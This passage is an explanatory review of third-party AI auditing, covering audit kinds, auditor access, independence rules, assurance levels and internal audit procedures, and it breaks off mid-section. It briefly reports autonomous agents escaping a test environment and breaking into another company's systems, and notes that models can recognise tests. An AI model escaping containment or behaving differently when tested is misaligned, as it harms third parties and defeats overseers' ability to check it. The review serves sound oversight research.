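# What makes third-party AI audits effective: procedure, timing of risk review and auditor independence

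## What an AI audit is and how its effectiveness can be judged

In an AI audit, an auditor systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against evidence and reports the findings to people who rely on them, such as a regulator, a customer or the public. Researchers began to audit algorithms under that name around 2014. Since then auditing has become a business and, in some places, a legal duty. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists seven laws and bills that call for audits or closely related measures. Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest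 capability of their time, also face demands for outside scrutiny. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) traces the latest of these demands partly to autonomous OpenAI agents that escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Three claims and where they come from

Advocates of AI auditing base much of their case on three claims. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) states that regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance, that attention to risk during the design of a system helps prevent harm before it occurs, and that the auditor's independence from the auditee (the company or body under audit) makes the evaluation more objective and professional. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024)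 repeats the three claims without citing sources. *Auditing Large Language Models* does cite sources, as does *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review article that gives one reference for each claim.

The source for procedure is Floridi's *Infraethics* (2017), a four-page editor's letter in a philosophy journal that has no data and does not cover audits. Floridi argues that trust, transparency and accountability resemble physical infrastructure because they make good conduct easier without being good conduct themselves. He points out that a society of Nazi fanatics could have high levels of trust and transparency and be no less evil for it. Applied to auditing, his argument implies that an orderly and open procedure is worth only as much as the standard it serves.

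The claim about early review goes back to a 2020 paper by Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama, which Holistic AI, an auditing firm they co-founded, now offers as a free download titled *AI Assurance Processes*. The large-language-model paper cites, among others, a later article, *Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022). *Algorithm Auditing* divides the development of an algorithm into five stages, from data collection to deployment, and lists checks on fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability for each. The scheme shows where early checks could go, but the researchers did not test whether checks at those points prevent harm.

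The evidence is strongest for auditor independence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gathers empirical studies of auditors in other fields, including environmental inspection, car emissions testing, credit rating and financial accounting, and concludes that auditees should ideally neither choose nor pay their auditors. However, none of those auditors examined AI systems. Mökander acknowledges this gap and leaves it to academic researchers to find out how well AI audits work in practice.

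### What separates an audit from a test

Suppose a tool reads job applications for a New York employer and scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and everyone above a cut-off gets an interview. An evaluation of this tool measures how it performs, for instance how often its high scorers turn out to do the job well. Developers evaluate frontier models in a similar way, often with standard sets of questions called benchmarks. An audit normally includes evaluations, but it adds audit criteria (the standard, rule or claim against which the auditor judges the results) and an audience that can act on the verdict. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for forensic DNA software, treats performance analysis as one part of a longer process in which the auditee must answer for the outcome.

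In a red-team exercise, people or other AI systems try to make an AI system misbehave. The method comes from computer security. A single success proves that a failure is possible, but even a week without one is weak evidence about how often the failure would occur in use. Cen and Alur note open questions about how well the method works for generative AI.

Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a standard, and an audit often supplies the evidence for it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, an independent "notified body" assesses certain high-risk systems, including facial recognition, before they go on the market with a CE label. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), a post from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU),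 gives the example of the national accreditation service approving laboratories that test for asbestos. A companion post (RTAU, 2021) recommends that developers first run their own red-team exercises and impact assessments, and that an outside body then test that work.

AI auditing draws on three older practices, according to Mökander. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. AI auditing takes from it the idea of a professional outsider who reports to people unable to check the accounts themselves. Safety auditing grew out of nineteenth-century workers' campaigns against dangerous workplaces. Safety auditors interview staff and study how an organisation behaves, because most accidents with engineered systems start with flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken parts. The third practice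 is the social science audit, a kind of field experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Such an audit does not need the consent of the party being tested, and researchers have examined many commercial AI systems in the same way.

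### Kinds of audit

In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organisation's own staff audit it, while in a third-party audit an outside body does. (In a second-party audit, a customer audits a supplier under their contract.) Definitions differ on whether an auditor hired by the organisation being audited counts as a third party. Raji and colleagues include such auditors, whereas Cen and Alur reserve the term for auditors the organisation did not hire. The wider definition has the advantage of separating whether the auditor is an outsider from whether ties of money, control, career or friendship could bias the auditor's judgement. It also allows for many kinds of outsider. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) counts civil society groups and academics as third-party assessors, along with commercial services.

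An audit described as third-party may not be very independent. The vendor HireVue commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its hiring software, but HireVue controlled the scope, handled the publicity and made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results. Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may function no differently from an internal one if the audited organization picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

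A compliance audit, such as New York's bias audit, checks whether a system meets set criteria. In the New York audit, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. This calculation still leaves room for judgement. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules require statistically significant results but don't specify how to establish significance, and that they forbid the auditor to infer an applicant's race or sex if the employer didn't record it. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the scores are related to ability.

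A risk audit is an open-ended search for what could go wrong. For a frontier model, a compliance auditor might check whether the developer ran the safety tests it had promised, while a risk auditor might examine what an autonomous agent could reach if its test environment failed to contain it. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for large language models, because the technology changes faster than the standards and each model has many uses. But without fixed criteria, two competent risk auditors can reach different verdicts, and an outsider cannot easily tell which is right.

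Audits also differ in the relationship between auditor and company. In an adversarial audit, the auditor works without privileged access, often to expose a harm, as when a researcher sends the hiring tool pairs of invented applications. In a collaborative audit, the company gives the auditor access and the two work together on improvements. Mökander and colleagues consider collaboration necessary for language models because developers hold most of the resources and know-how. They cite Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) in support of both collaboration and independence, although the two are in tension. When the hiring-software company Pymetrics underwent what its auditors called a "cooperative audit", it helped frame the questions, which in the view of Raji and colleagues compromised the auditors' independence.

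Audits also differ in what they examine. Suppose that the New York hiring tool runs on a frontier model from another company. A governance audit would examine that company's accountability structures, quality management and methods of gathering training data. A model audit would measure the model's capabilities and limits after its initial training and before release. It could not establish how an employer will set the cut-off score. An application audit would check whether the finished hiring tool complies with the law, then track its effects on applicants over time. Mökander and colleagues want the three audits connected, so that the tool's auditors learn of limits found in the model, and the people who next redesign the model learn of complaints about the tool. For frontier companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise covers the whole organisation, and it sets out graded levels of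 assurance, meaning how much justified confidence an audit gives to those who rely on it.

Any of these kinds of audit can take place before deployment, when changes may still prevent harm, or afterwards, when real effects are visible. Most AI audits assess a system at a single point in time. New York requires an audit every year, but a vendor may alter the tool between audits. Continuous monitoring would cover those intervals, but it would require an ongoing arrangement between auditor and auditee.

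### What the auditor can see

How much an auditor can learn depends on their access. Koshiyama and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from checklists about the development process to everything the developer knows. Four broad categories are enough for most purposes.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Submit invented applications, read the scores | Send prompts, read the replies |
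| Grey-box | Some information from behind the output | Compare past scores with how the applicants fared | See the probability of each possible next word |
| White-box | The model's weights (its learned parameters) and internal activity | Trace how parts of an application move the score | Search the network's internal activity for signs of deception |
| Documents and staff | Records, logs, policies, interviews | Read how the vendor chose its training data | Ask engineers what they knew before an incident |

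Researchers define the middle category, "gray box," differently. Koshiyama and colleagues use the term when the auditor can compare predictions with real outcomes, while Cen and Alur use it for access to a model's output probabilities.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. The same training data can yield many different models, so inspecting the data cannot establish how the finished system behaves, whereas querying the system tests it directly. Black-box tests also protect the company's trade secrets and can be reused on other models. However, these tests cannot show what the engineers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", and posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit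 of the training procedure might have made the company justify that choice. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

Cen and Alur also assume that black-box answers reflect how a system behaves in practice, an assumption that has weakened. Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, note that some models can recognise a test and that developers could pass off the response to one input as the response to another. They have since measured how accuracy changes with the auditor's access, data and computing power.

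Auditors can have generous access of one kind and none of another. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face breach consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which Cen and Alur regard as the minimum access.

### Four meanings of "effective"

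"Effective" can mean that an audit finds real faults. A competent auditor who tests regularly can still miss them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran regular tests of facial recognition software but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. As Raji and colleagues recount, it therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. An audit can also report a fault that does not exist. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models and showed that hidden details of the test software could produce its conclusions. None of the results met their conditions for a confirmed finding. The study is small, but it gives reason to ask whether an auditor's tools have been checked, and by whom.

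In a second sense, an audit is effective if the auditor reports truthfully. An auditor who finds that the hiring tool rejects too many women may understate the finding, or the client may withhold it. Truthfulness can be measured with a back-check, in which another party repeats the measurement and compares the result with the auditor's report. In HireVue's case, the company controlled public access to the findings. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. California's law on frontier models did not require the company to report the incident, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover it.

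Others judge an audit by whether the auditee fixes what the auditor found, which can be tested by returning later and measuring the same fault again. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats the communication of results as a stage that must lead to sanctions of some kind, even if only through an audience that can press for change. Without sanctions, a vendor can receive the report and change nothing.

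The last meaning of effectiveness is that the audit reduces harm, which is what justifies the expense. For the hiring tool, this means that fewer qualified people are turned away because of their sex or race. A better impact ratio is only a proxy for this, because the vendor could equalise the ratio by adjusting scores at random and leave able applicants of every group no better off. With frontier models, the harms of greatest concern are rare and may never have happened yet, so a year without them is weak evidence that an audit worked.

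Researchers mostly study one of these outcomes at a time because each requires a different kind of study. To measure detection, they need to know the true faults beforehand, which usually means building them into a system in a laboratory. Goyal and colleagues, for example, trained 1,650 small classifiers with known differences between groups so that they could score an auditor's estimates. To measure truthful reporting, researchers need real auditors with real clients, and someone to repeat the auditors' work. A study of repairs needs months of follow-up, and a study of harm needs a comparison group large enough to separate the audit's effect from everything else that changed. The studies that Raji and colleagues collected therefore measure different things, such as the accuracy of pollution reports, the pass rates of car inspectors, restatements of company accounts and patients' impressions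 of hospital cleanliness.

AI auditors tend to assess whatever is easiest to measure. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of AI audits, found that technical performance was assessed in 69 per cent of the documents it covers, safety in 22 per cent, and recourse or redress for harm in 15.5 per cent. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write that few existing resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

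Each of the four outcomes depends on the one before it, so a good result on one can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a set of AI systems has 100 serious faults. Auditors find 80 and report three quarters of those, or 60, and the companies fix a quarter of the reported faults, or 15. If the auditors found all 100 faults and the other rates stayed the same, they would report 75 and the companies would fix about 19. A study of detection would correctly record a large improvement, but only about four more faults would be fixed. If detection stayed at 80 and the repair rate doubled, 15 more would be fixed.

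Multiplication can understate or overstate an audit's effect. A vendor that expects an audit may repair its tool before the auditor arrives. RTAU lists this effect among the reasons for having outside audits, but a count of repairs made after the report would miss it. On the other hand, an employer who would have watched an unaudited hiring tool closely may stop watching once the tool has passed, in which case a clean report on a faulty tool can do more harm than no report.

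## The view that independence comes first

A company that wants a clean report can hire the firm most likely to be gentle, limit the audit to its best product, choose which records the auditor reads, and keep the report private if the findings are bad. None of this requires a dishonest auditor, and each decision can pass for ordinary contracting. People who put independence first argue that an auditor's skill cannot make up for these decisions, because the company has already determined what the auditor will see and what others will learn about it.

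Raji and colleagues begin with Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and Facebook, which reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. An outside auditor hired by the company is in a similar position because it could lose the client. The company also decides how much the auditor can examine. The HireVue audit covered the documentation for just one of the vendor's assessments and included no independent test of its data or models. A company can also use a sound test to draw attention away from other problems. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a civil liberties organisation's test method, while it faced legal action over how it had obtained its face data.

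### Five features of an audit system

Raji and colleagues looked for what protects an audit from this kind of control by comparing 13 American audit schemes, from organic labelling to nursing home inspections, on five features.

The first is who picks the target and sets the scope. They want auditors to ask precise questions. An auditor will get further by asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act than by asking whether it is biased. They also propose a national system for reporting AI incidents, since complaints can help auditors decide where to look. For example, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections.

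The second feature, independence, covers who selects and pays the auditor and whether auditors must rotate between clients. They recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. The third feature is the auditor's privileges, meaning access to information and protection from retaliation. One study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC found that its auditors had missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand. In AI, outsiders can face legal threats just for studying a system. New York University researchers received a cease-and-desist letter when they studied Facebook's advertising system.

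The fourth feature is professional standards. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. The last feature is what happens after the audit. Raji and colleagues propose a register that holds at least a summary of every audit, so that a company can't hide an unfavourable one.

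In six of the ten third-party schemes that Raji and colleagues tabulate, including the audit of public companies' accounts, the auditee both selects and pays the auditor, which complicates any simple rule against letting the auditee pay. But all six also require accreditation, which an auditor who is too lenient could lose. AI auditing has no comparable check. Their warning that an outside audit can amount to an internal one is therefore about auditee control combined with weak follow-up, not payment alone. They inferred this from the schemes' design and did not measure the combined effect. They also accept that internal audits have value, and suggest that the features of a scheme may depend on one another, so that access, for instance, may help only if the auditor is independent.

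### Assurance levels for frontier companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes a design for auditing frontier developers that addresses the same concern. These companies volunteer for outside assessments and negotiate most contracts in private. They also control access to their next model, which gives assessors a reason to soften their conclusions about the current one.

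The proposal also describes a second problem, abstraction error, in which an auditor may assess what they examined correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an auditor might confirm that a flagship chatbot is well controlled but never see an internal tool with much broader permissions. Or the company might change a filter after the audit, so the findings describe a system no longer in use.

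The auditor would state at the start which risks the audit covers and which of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it uses. The level determines how much time and access the auditor needs. The final report would give the scope, level, conclusions and reasoning, so that readers could tell what the auditor checked and what it assumed.

| Level | Time and access | What the reader takes on trust | Independence rules | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
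|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | The company's own statements, and that its documents match its practice | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of revenue, disclosed contract terms | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
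| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Payment from someone other than the auditee | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks or a flaw in long-studied cryptography | Several independently selected audit teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

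At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release procedure. An auditor would need AAL-3 to say that the company had carried out no large training run in secret. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and should satisfy a reader who assumes the company is trying to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, run from $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

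The independence rules are stricter at higher assurance levels. An auditor paid by the auditee can offer moderate assurance at most. This is less strict than banning such payment, and it allows most current assessments.

Other safeguards would apply to the people and firms. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and other team members would disclose any they held. Firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, and anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm would first observe a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for the auditor who demands the least access. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies, would inspect AI auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation.

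Some of these rules will be hard to apply because there are so few frontier developers. In other professions, a firm's independence comes into question once a single client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of its fees, but *Frontier AI Auditing* expects that AI auditors may need a higher limit. It recommends no particular way of paying for audits, because evidence on the alternatives is scarce. Its authors have an interest in the spread of auditing, since they include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate frontier models and could expect more work as a result.

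Brundage has had to work out such rules for his own non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says it is trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. The Decoder reported that it has also taken donations from employees of leading AI companies.

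In August 2026, AVERI published an account of a pilot test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that used secure hardware to hide the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI took no payment. However, it could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified that the hardware was running as agreed. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, so the public learned how the test worked but not how the model scored. The pilot was strong on payment and weak on disclosure, two of the five features that Raji and colleagues list.

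Brundage has suggested paying for audits on a larger scale either with pooled industry money or under a rule that auditees "can pay but not select" their auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* develops the first idea, with frontier companies contributing to a common fund. A pool would make an auditor less dependent on any one client. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund, so the auditors' independence would depend heavily on who awarded the contracts.

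### Minimum conditions for an evaluator

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, AVERI and five other organisations founded in December 2025, has published a shorter list of demands called AEF-1. As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, an evaluator must at least be able to make open-ended queries to the model and ideally have access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The methods should be transparent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

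Practice can fall well below this floor. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, whose report METR published, lacked access to the main model. According to MINT Research, they also agreed to a scope that excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The comparison is loose because AEF-1 was written for evaluations of AI systems, not investigations of incidents. Still, METR, one of the forum's founders, accepted terms that fell short on both access and scope.

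Adan and colleagues object that the organisations behind such standards already have the resources to meet them. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, and asked who controlled the computing power, funding and model access in each. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute devised new tests for fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure had partial independence at most. The study relies on public documents, which may leave out some of what participants did. It still identifies a form of dependence that rules on fees and shareholdings don't cover. An evaluator with no financial tie to the developer may be unable to repeat a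 test once computing credits provided by someone else run out.

### Public or private auditors

Governments could avoid some of these ties by doing the auditing themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine audit regimes in high-risk industries to see when public bodies take on the work. They argue that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient if the auditee does the hiring, but a reason to do the job well if a public body does.

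They propose a three-step decision. A government first asks how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risk is, how hard the auditee's claims are to verify, and how sensitive the information is. It then asks who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently given the number of audits. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits both answers. In nuclear plant cybersecurity, where a failure could be catastrophic and the information is restricted, public bodies judge the evidence themselves. Radio devices are numerous and varied and the potential harm is relatively low, so private parties do most of the checking.

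Stein and colleagues conclude that, for advanced AI, public bodies should be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks such as threats to national security. In their view, private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of public staff. That is a large number for this field. *Frontier AI Auditing* put the specialised workforce of non-profits and government institutes at only a few hundred people in total.

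The nine cases offer limited support for these recommendations. Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the industry, and did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. They scored the industries with rough proxies, such as the number of Google News results as a measure of public concern. They found that governments tend to take over audits when the stakes are high, which could be good design or simply a response to public pressure.

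### The reply: independence can be empty

An auditor with no ties to the company may also know little about it. Although Raji and colleagues emphasize independence, they call the lack of access the most serious weakness of current AI auditing. They also give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, an independent body that lacked the means to judge medical devices that use AI for itself and has largely relied on companies' own tests, on limited past data. An auditor in that position can be honest and still have only the company's information to report.

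Strict independence can also reduce auditors' expertise. Many of the people who understand frontier models best hold shares in the companies that make them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, it proposes letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no such ties. Rotating auditors also loses expertise, because an auditor who has just learned how a company's systems fit together must hand over to one who hasn't.

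Developers tend to rely first on their own staff's expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessment as a complement to internal teams' work, to be used "where appropriate". The evaluation organisation Apollo Research agrees that a developer's engineers are best placed to investigate the failures they are already working on. But according to MINT Research, Apollo argues that outsiders matter most for the problems a company has least reason to examine. If Apollo is right, developers are poorly placed to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

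### What the view predicts

If independence comes first, reports should become more accurate when someone other than the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, even if the auditors, task and access stay the same. A back-check could detect this, and researchers have run field experiments of that kind on auditor pay in other industries. If selection matters more than payment, Brundage's rule that auditees may pay auditors but not select them should capture most of the gain. More access should do little to improve reports by auditors who still depend on the auditee, because they would find more but also withhold more. Where auditees do choose and pay their auditors, audit quality should be higher if an overseer can punish leniency, which is part of the case for licensing auditors by law.

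The view predicts that auditors will be less truthful than others if the auditee chooses and pays them and nobody oversees them, so evidence that they are equally truthful would count against it. The reply predicts that independent auditors with little access or expertise will be truthful but miss most of what matters. These predictions could both be correct, since the first is about reporting and the second is about detection.

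The earlier example of 100 serious faults shows how a loss of expertise could cancel out the gain from independence. In that example, auditors found 80 faults and reported 60, and companies fixed 15. If independence made the auditors report everything they found, they would report 80 and companies would fix 20. But if the rules that secured independence also drove away so much expertise that the auditors found only 60 faults, they would report 60 and companies would fix 15, the same as before.

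## The view that sound procedure and early review come first

Those who put procedure first want auditors to follow a defined process, work with the developer, and start while engineers are still making design decisions. Many outside auditors arrive when a system is already in use, after the developer has chosen the training data, decided what the system should optimise and sold it to customers. An independent auditor can still report a fault then, but may be unable to find its cause, and the fault may already have hurt people.

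Deborah Raji, the lead author of *Outsider Oversight*, helped make this case two years before that study. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue that a company's own auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model and talk to the engineers who made the choices, while outsiders often see only the finished model's outputs. Auditors who start early can also advise the company to drop a project.

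Supporters of this view also expect a fixed method to make companies take findings more seriously. Audits depend on human judgement, so a company that dislikes a verdict can dismiss it as one person's opinion. In surveys of tax compliance in several countries, a fixed and vetted method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the result and pay in full. But tax authorities can also force companies to pay, while most AI auditors have no power to enforce their findings.

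Raji and colleagues' other main example is aviation. They credit decades of joint work by manufacturers, airlines and regulators for commercial airlines' rate of about one accident for every two million flights. That rate can't show how much of the improvement came from documented procedures and how much from regulators' power to ground aircraft. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that commercial pressure can erode safety standards, citing the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

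### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues set out an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants software to screen for child abuse. The auditors judge both projects against the consultancy's own ethical principles.

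In the scoping stage, the product team hands over its requirements document and a statement of the principles it is meant to follow. The auditors have little contact with the system itself at this point. They write an ethical review of the intended use with help from independent experts and members of marginalised groups. They also write a social impact assessment of how severe the harms could be. The photo booth might annoy or exclude some customers, while the screening software could miss a child who later dies or lead to the separation of a family that would have recovered.

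Mapping covers the people involved and the development process. The auditors draw up a stakeholder map of who worked on the system and in what role, and write a field study based on interviews with engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences. For the photo booth, they would note that the camera may not respond to autistic customers whose expressions differ from those it was trained to recognize.

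In the artifact collection stage, the auditors work through a checklist of documents that the engineers should already have. The most important are the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where the training data came from. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the team write it. The smile detector's datasheet shows that 78 per cent of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors would know to check how the detector handles older customers.

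Most of the testing happens only at this stage, and the auditors use the FMEA to decide what to test first. They try to make the system fail, record the results, and produce a risk chart that rates each failure high, middle or low based on its likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a remediation plan with the engineers. They write a summary report and collect everything in a design history file, a record that American law requires of medical device makers. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The consultancy might delay or cancel the child abuse software.

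The framework shows how early documents can guide later tests, but both clients are fictional, so it provides no evidence that auditors who follow it find more faults. It also sets no pass mark, such as how close a model's performance must be across groups. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and Raji and colleagues suggest that similar standards could be developed for ethical harms. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, the company that such an audit would examine. They concede that internal auditors share an interest with their employer, and they present the design history file partly as material for outside auditors.

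### Collaboration across three layers

Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors at every level, but they also say that audits of large language models need "active collaboration" from the developer. Outsiders can test a released product without help, but they need the company to give them access before they can test an unreleased model or review how the company chose the training data. Mökander and colleagues also claim that audits work best when auditors and developers collaborate, but they base this only on earlier research.

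Collaboration matters more in some of their three layers than in others. A governance auditor builds a dated record of how the company developed the model and maps who is responsible for what, which requires access to offices, staff, documents and training data. The full report goes to the company's directors and usually stays private. A model auditor needs access to the model and its training data but not to the company's internal processes. This auditor would measure at least the model's performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, its truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract personal data from it. An application auditor also checks that the product fits the model's intended use. This auditor can often work just by querying the product, and should publish at least a summary of the results.

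For the New York hiring tool, the application auditor would record which applicants the tool rejected and send those records to the model's developer. The governance auditor would then check that the developer has a way to use the records when it next redesigns the model.

By this account, the case for collaboration is strong for governance and model audits and much weaker for application audits. Mökander and colleagues mention a study in which outside researchers found that commercial gender-classification systems were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their systems after publication, although the researchers had not worked with them. The three-layer plan draws on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, including some with developers at frontier companies, but nobody had tried it as a whole.

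### What a set procedure contains

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of a procedure for outside auditors. It adapts the methods of financial auditing to AI. Everyone who wrote it works for BABL AI, a company that sells audits and has used the framework since 2022 for audits under New York's hiring law.

The procedure starts with criteria that an auditor can judge clearly from the evidence. Lam and colleagues wrote 14 for the New York law. Eight concern the impact ratios, and the others cover whether someone at the company is accountable for bias and whether it has assessed the risks. The law requires only the ratios, but a ratio depends on earlier choices, such as what counts as being selected. If a tool lists candidates over several pages and recruiters mostly contact those on the first, a candidate's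 position in the list may matter more than their score. An auditor could catch this by reading the risk assessment, but not by checking the arithmetic alone.

The auditee then submits its evidence. Lam and colleagues prefer that the company run the tests itself and the auditor verify them, for instance by reading official messages or watching staff repeat a calculation. They argue that auditors who run their own tests are judging their own work, but admit that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

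An auditor who can't check everything needs a rule for sampling, which Lam and colleagues do not provide. If the hiring tool's vendor has 200 records of its design decisions and 10 are false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all the false ones. If the auditor checks 60, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. If the vendor picks the records, the auditor may never see a false one. The closest thing to a sampling rule for frontier models is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which reports that assessors usually repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating those tests is a sensible way to look for errors, but it can't show how common errors are among the other results.

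The auditor also needs a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change the decision of someone relying on the report. Suppose the criteria require an impact ratio of at least 0.80. If the vendor reports 0.81 and the true figure is 0.79, the error is material because it turns a fail into a pass. The same error matters much less if the vendor reports 0.95 and the true figure is 0.93. Lam and colleagues leave materiality to the auditor's judgement and suggest no figure, so two auditors could follow their procedure and still disagree.

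At the end, the auditor gives a reasoned opinion. Financial auditors have four standard opinions, including a disclaimer, in which they decline to give an opinion and explain why. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the verdict is positive, positive with comments, or negative. New York requires no verdict, and a tool can comply with the law without passing its audit. Lam and colleagues want the auditor to publish an overall outcome and whether the tool met each criterion.

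Before publication, the auditee may have a right of reply. Lam and colleagues would let it correct only factual errors and omissions that materially affect the report. OpenAI had a much broader right in the Hugging Face investigation, where it could remove any non-public information.

Even with a complete procedure, an auditor can be lenient. Lam and colleagues warn that almost nothing stops AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that a firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. Their procedure therefore relies on a regulator or professional body to supervise the people who use it.

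### What developers ask for

The Frontier Model Forum's members and OpenAI are themselves audited, so their advice on outside assessment is also advice on how others should examine them. But they also know things about testing frontier models that most outsiders don't.

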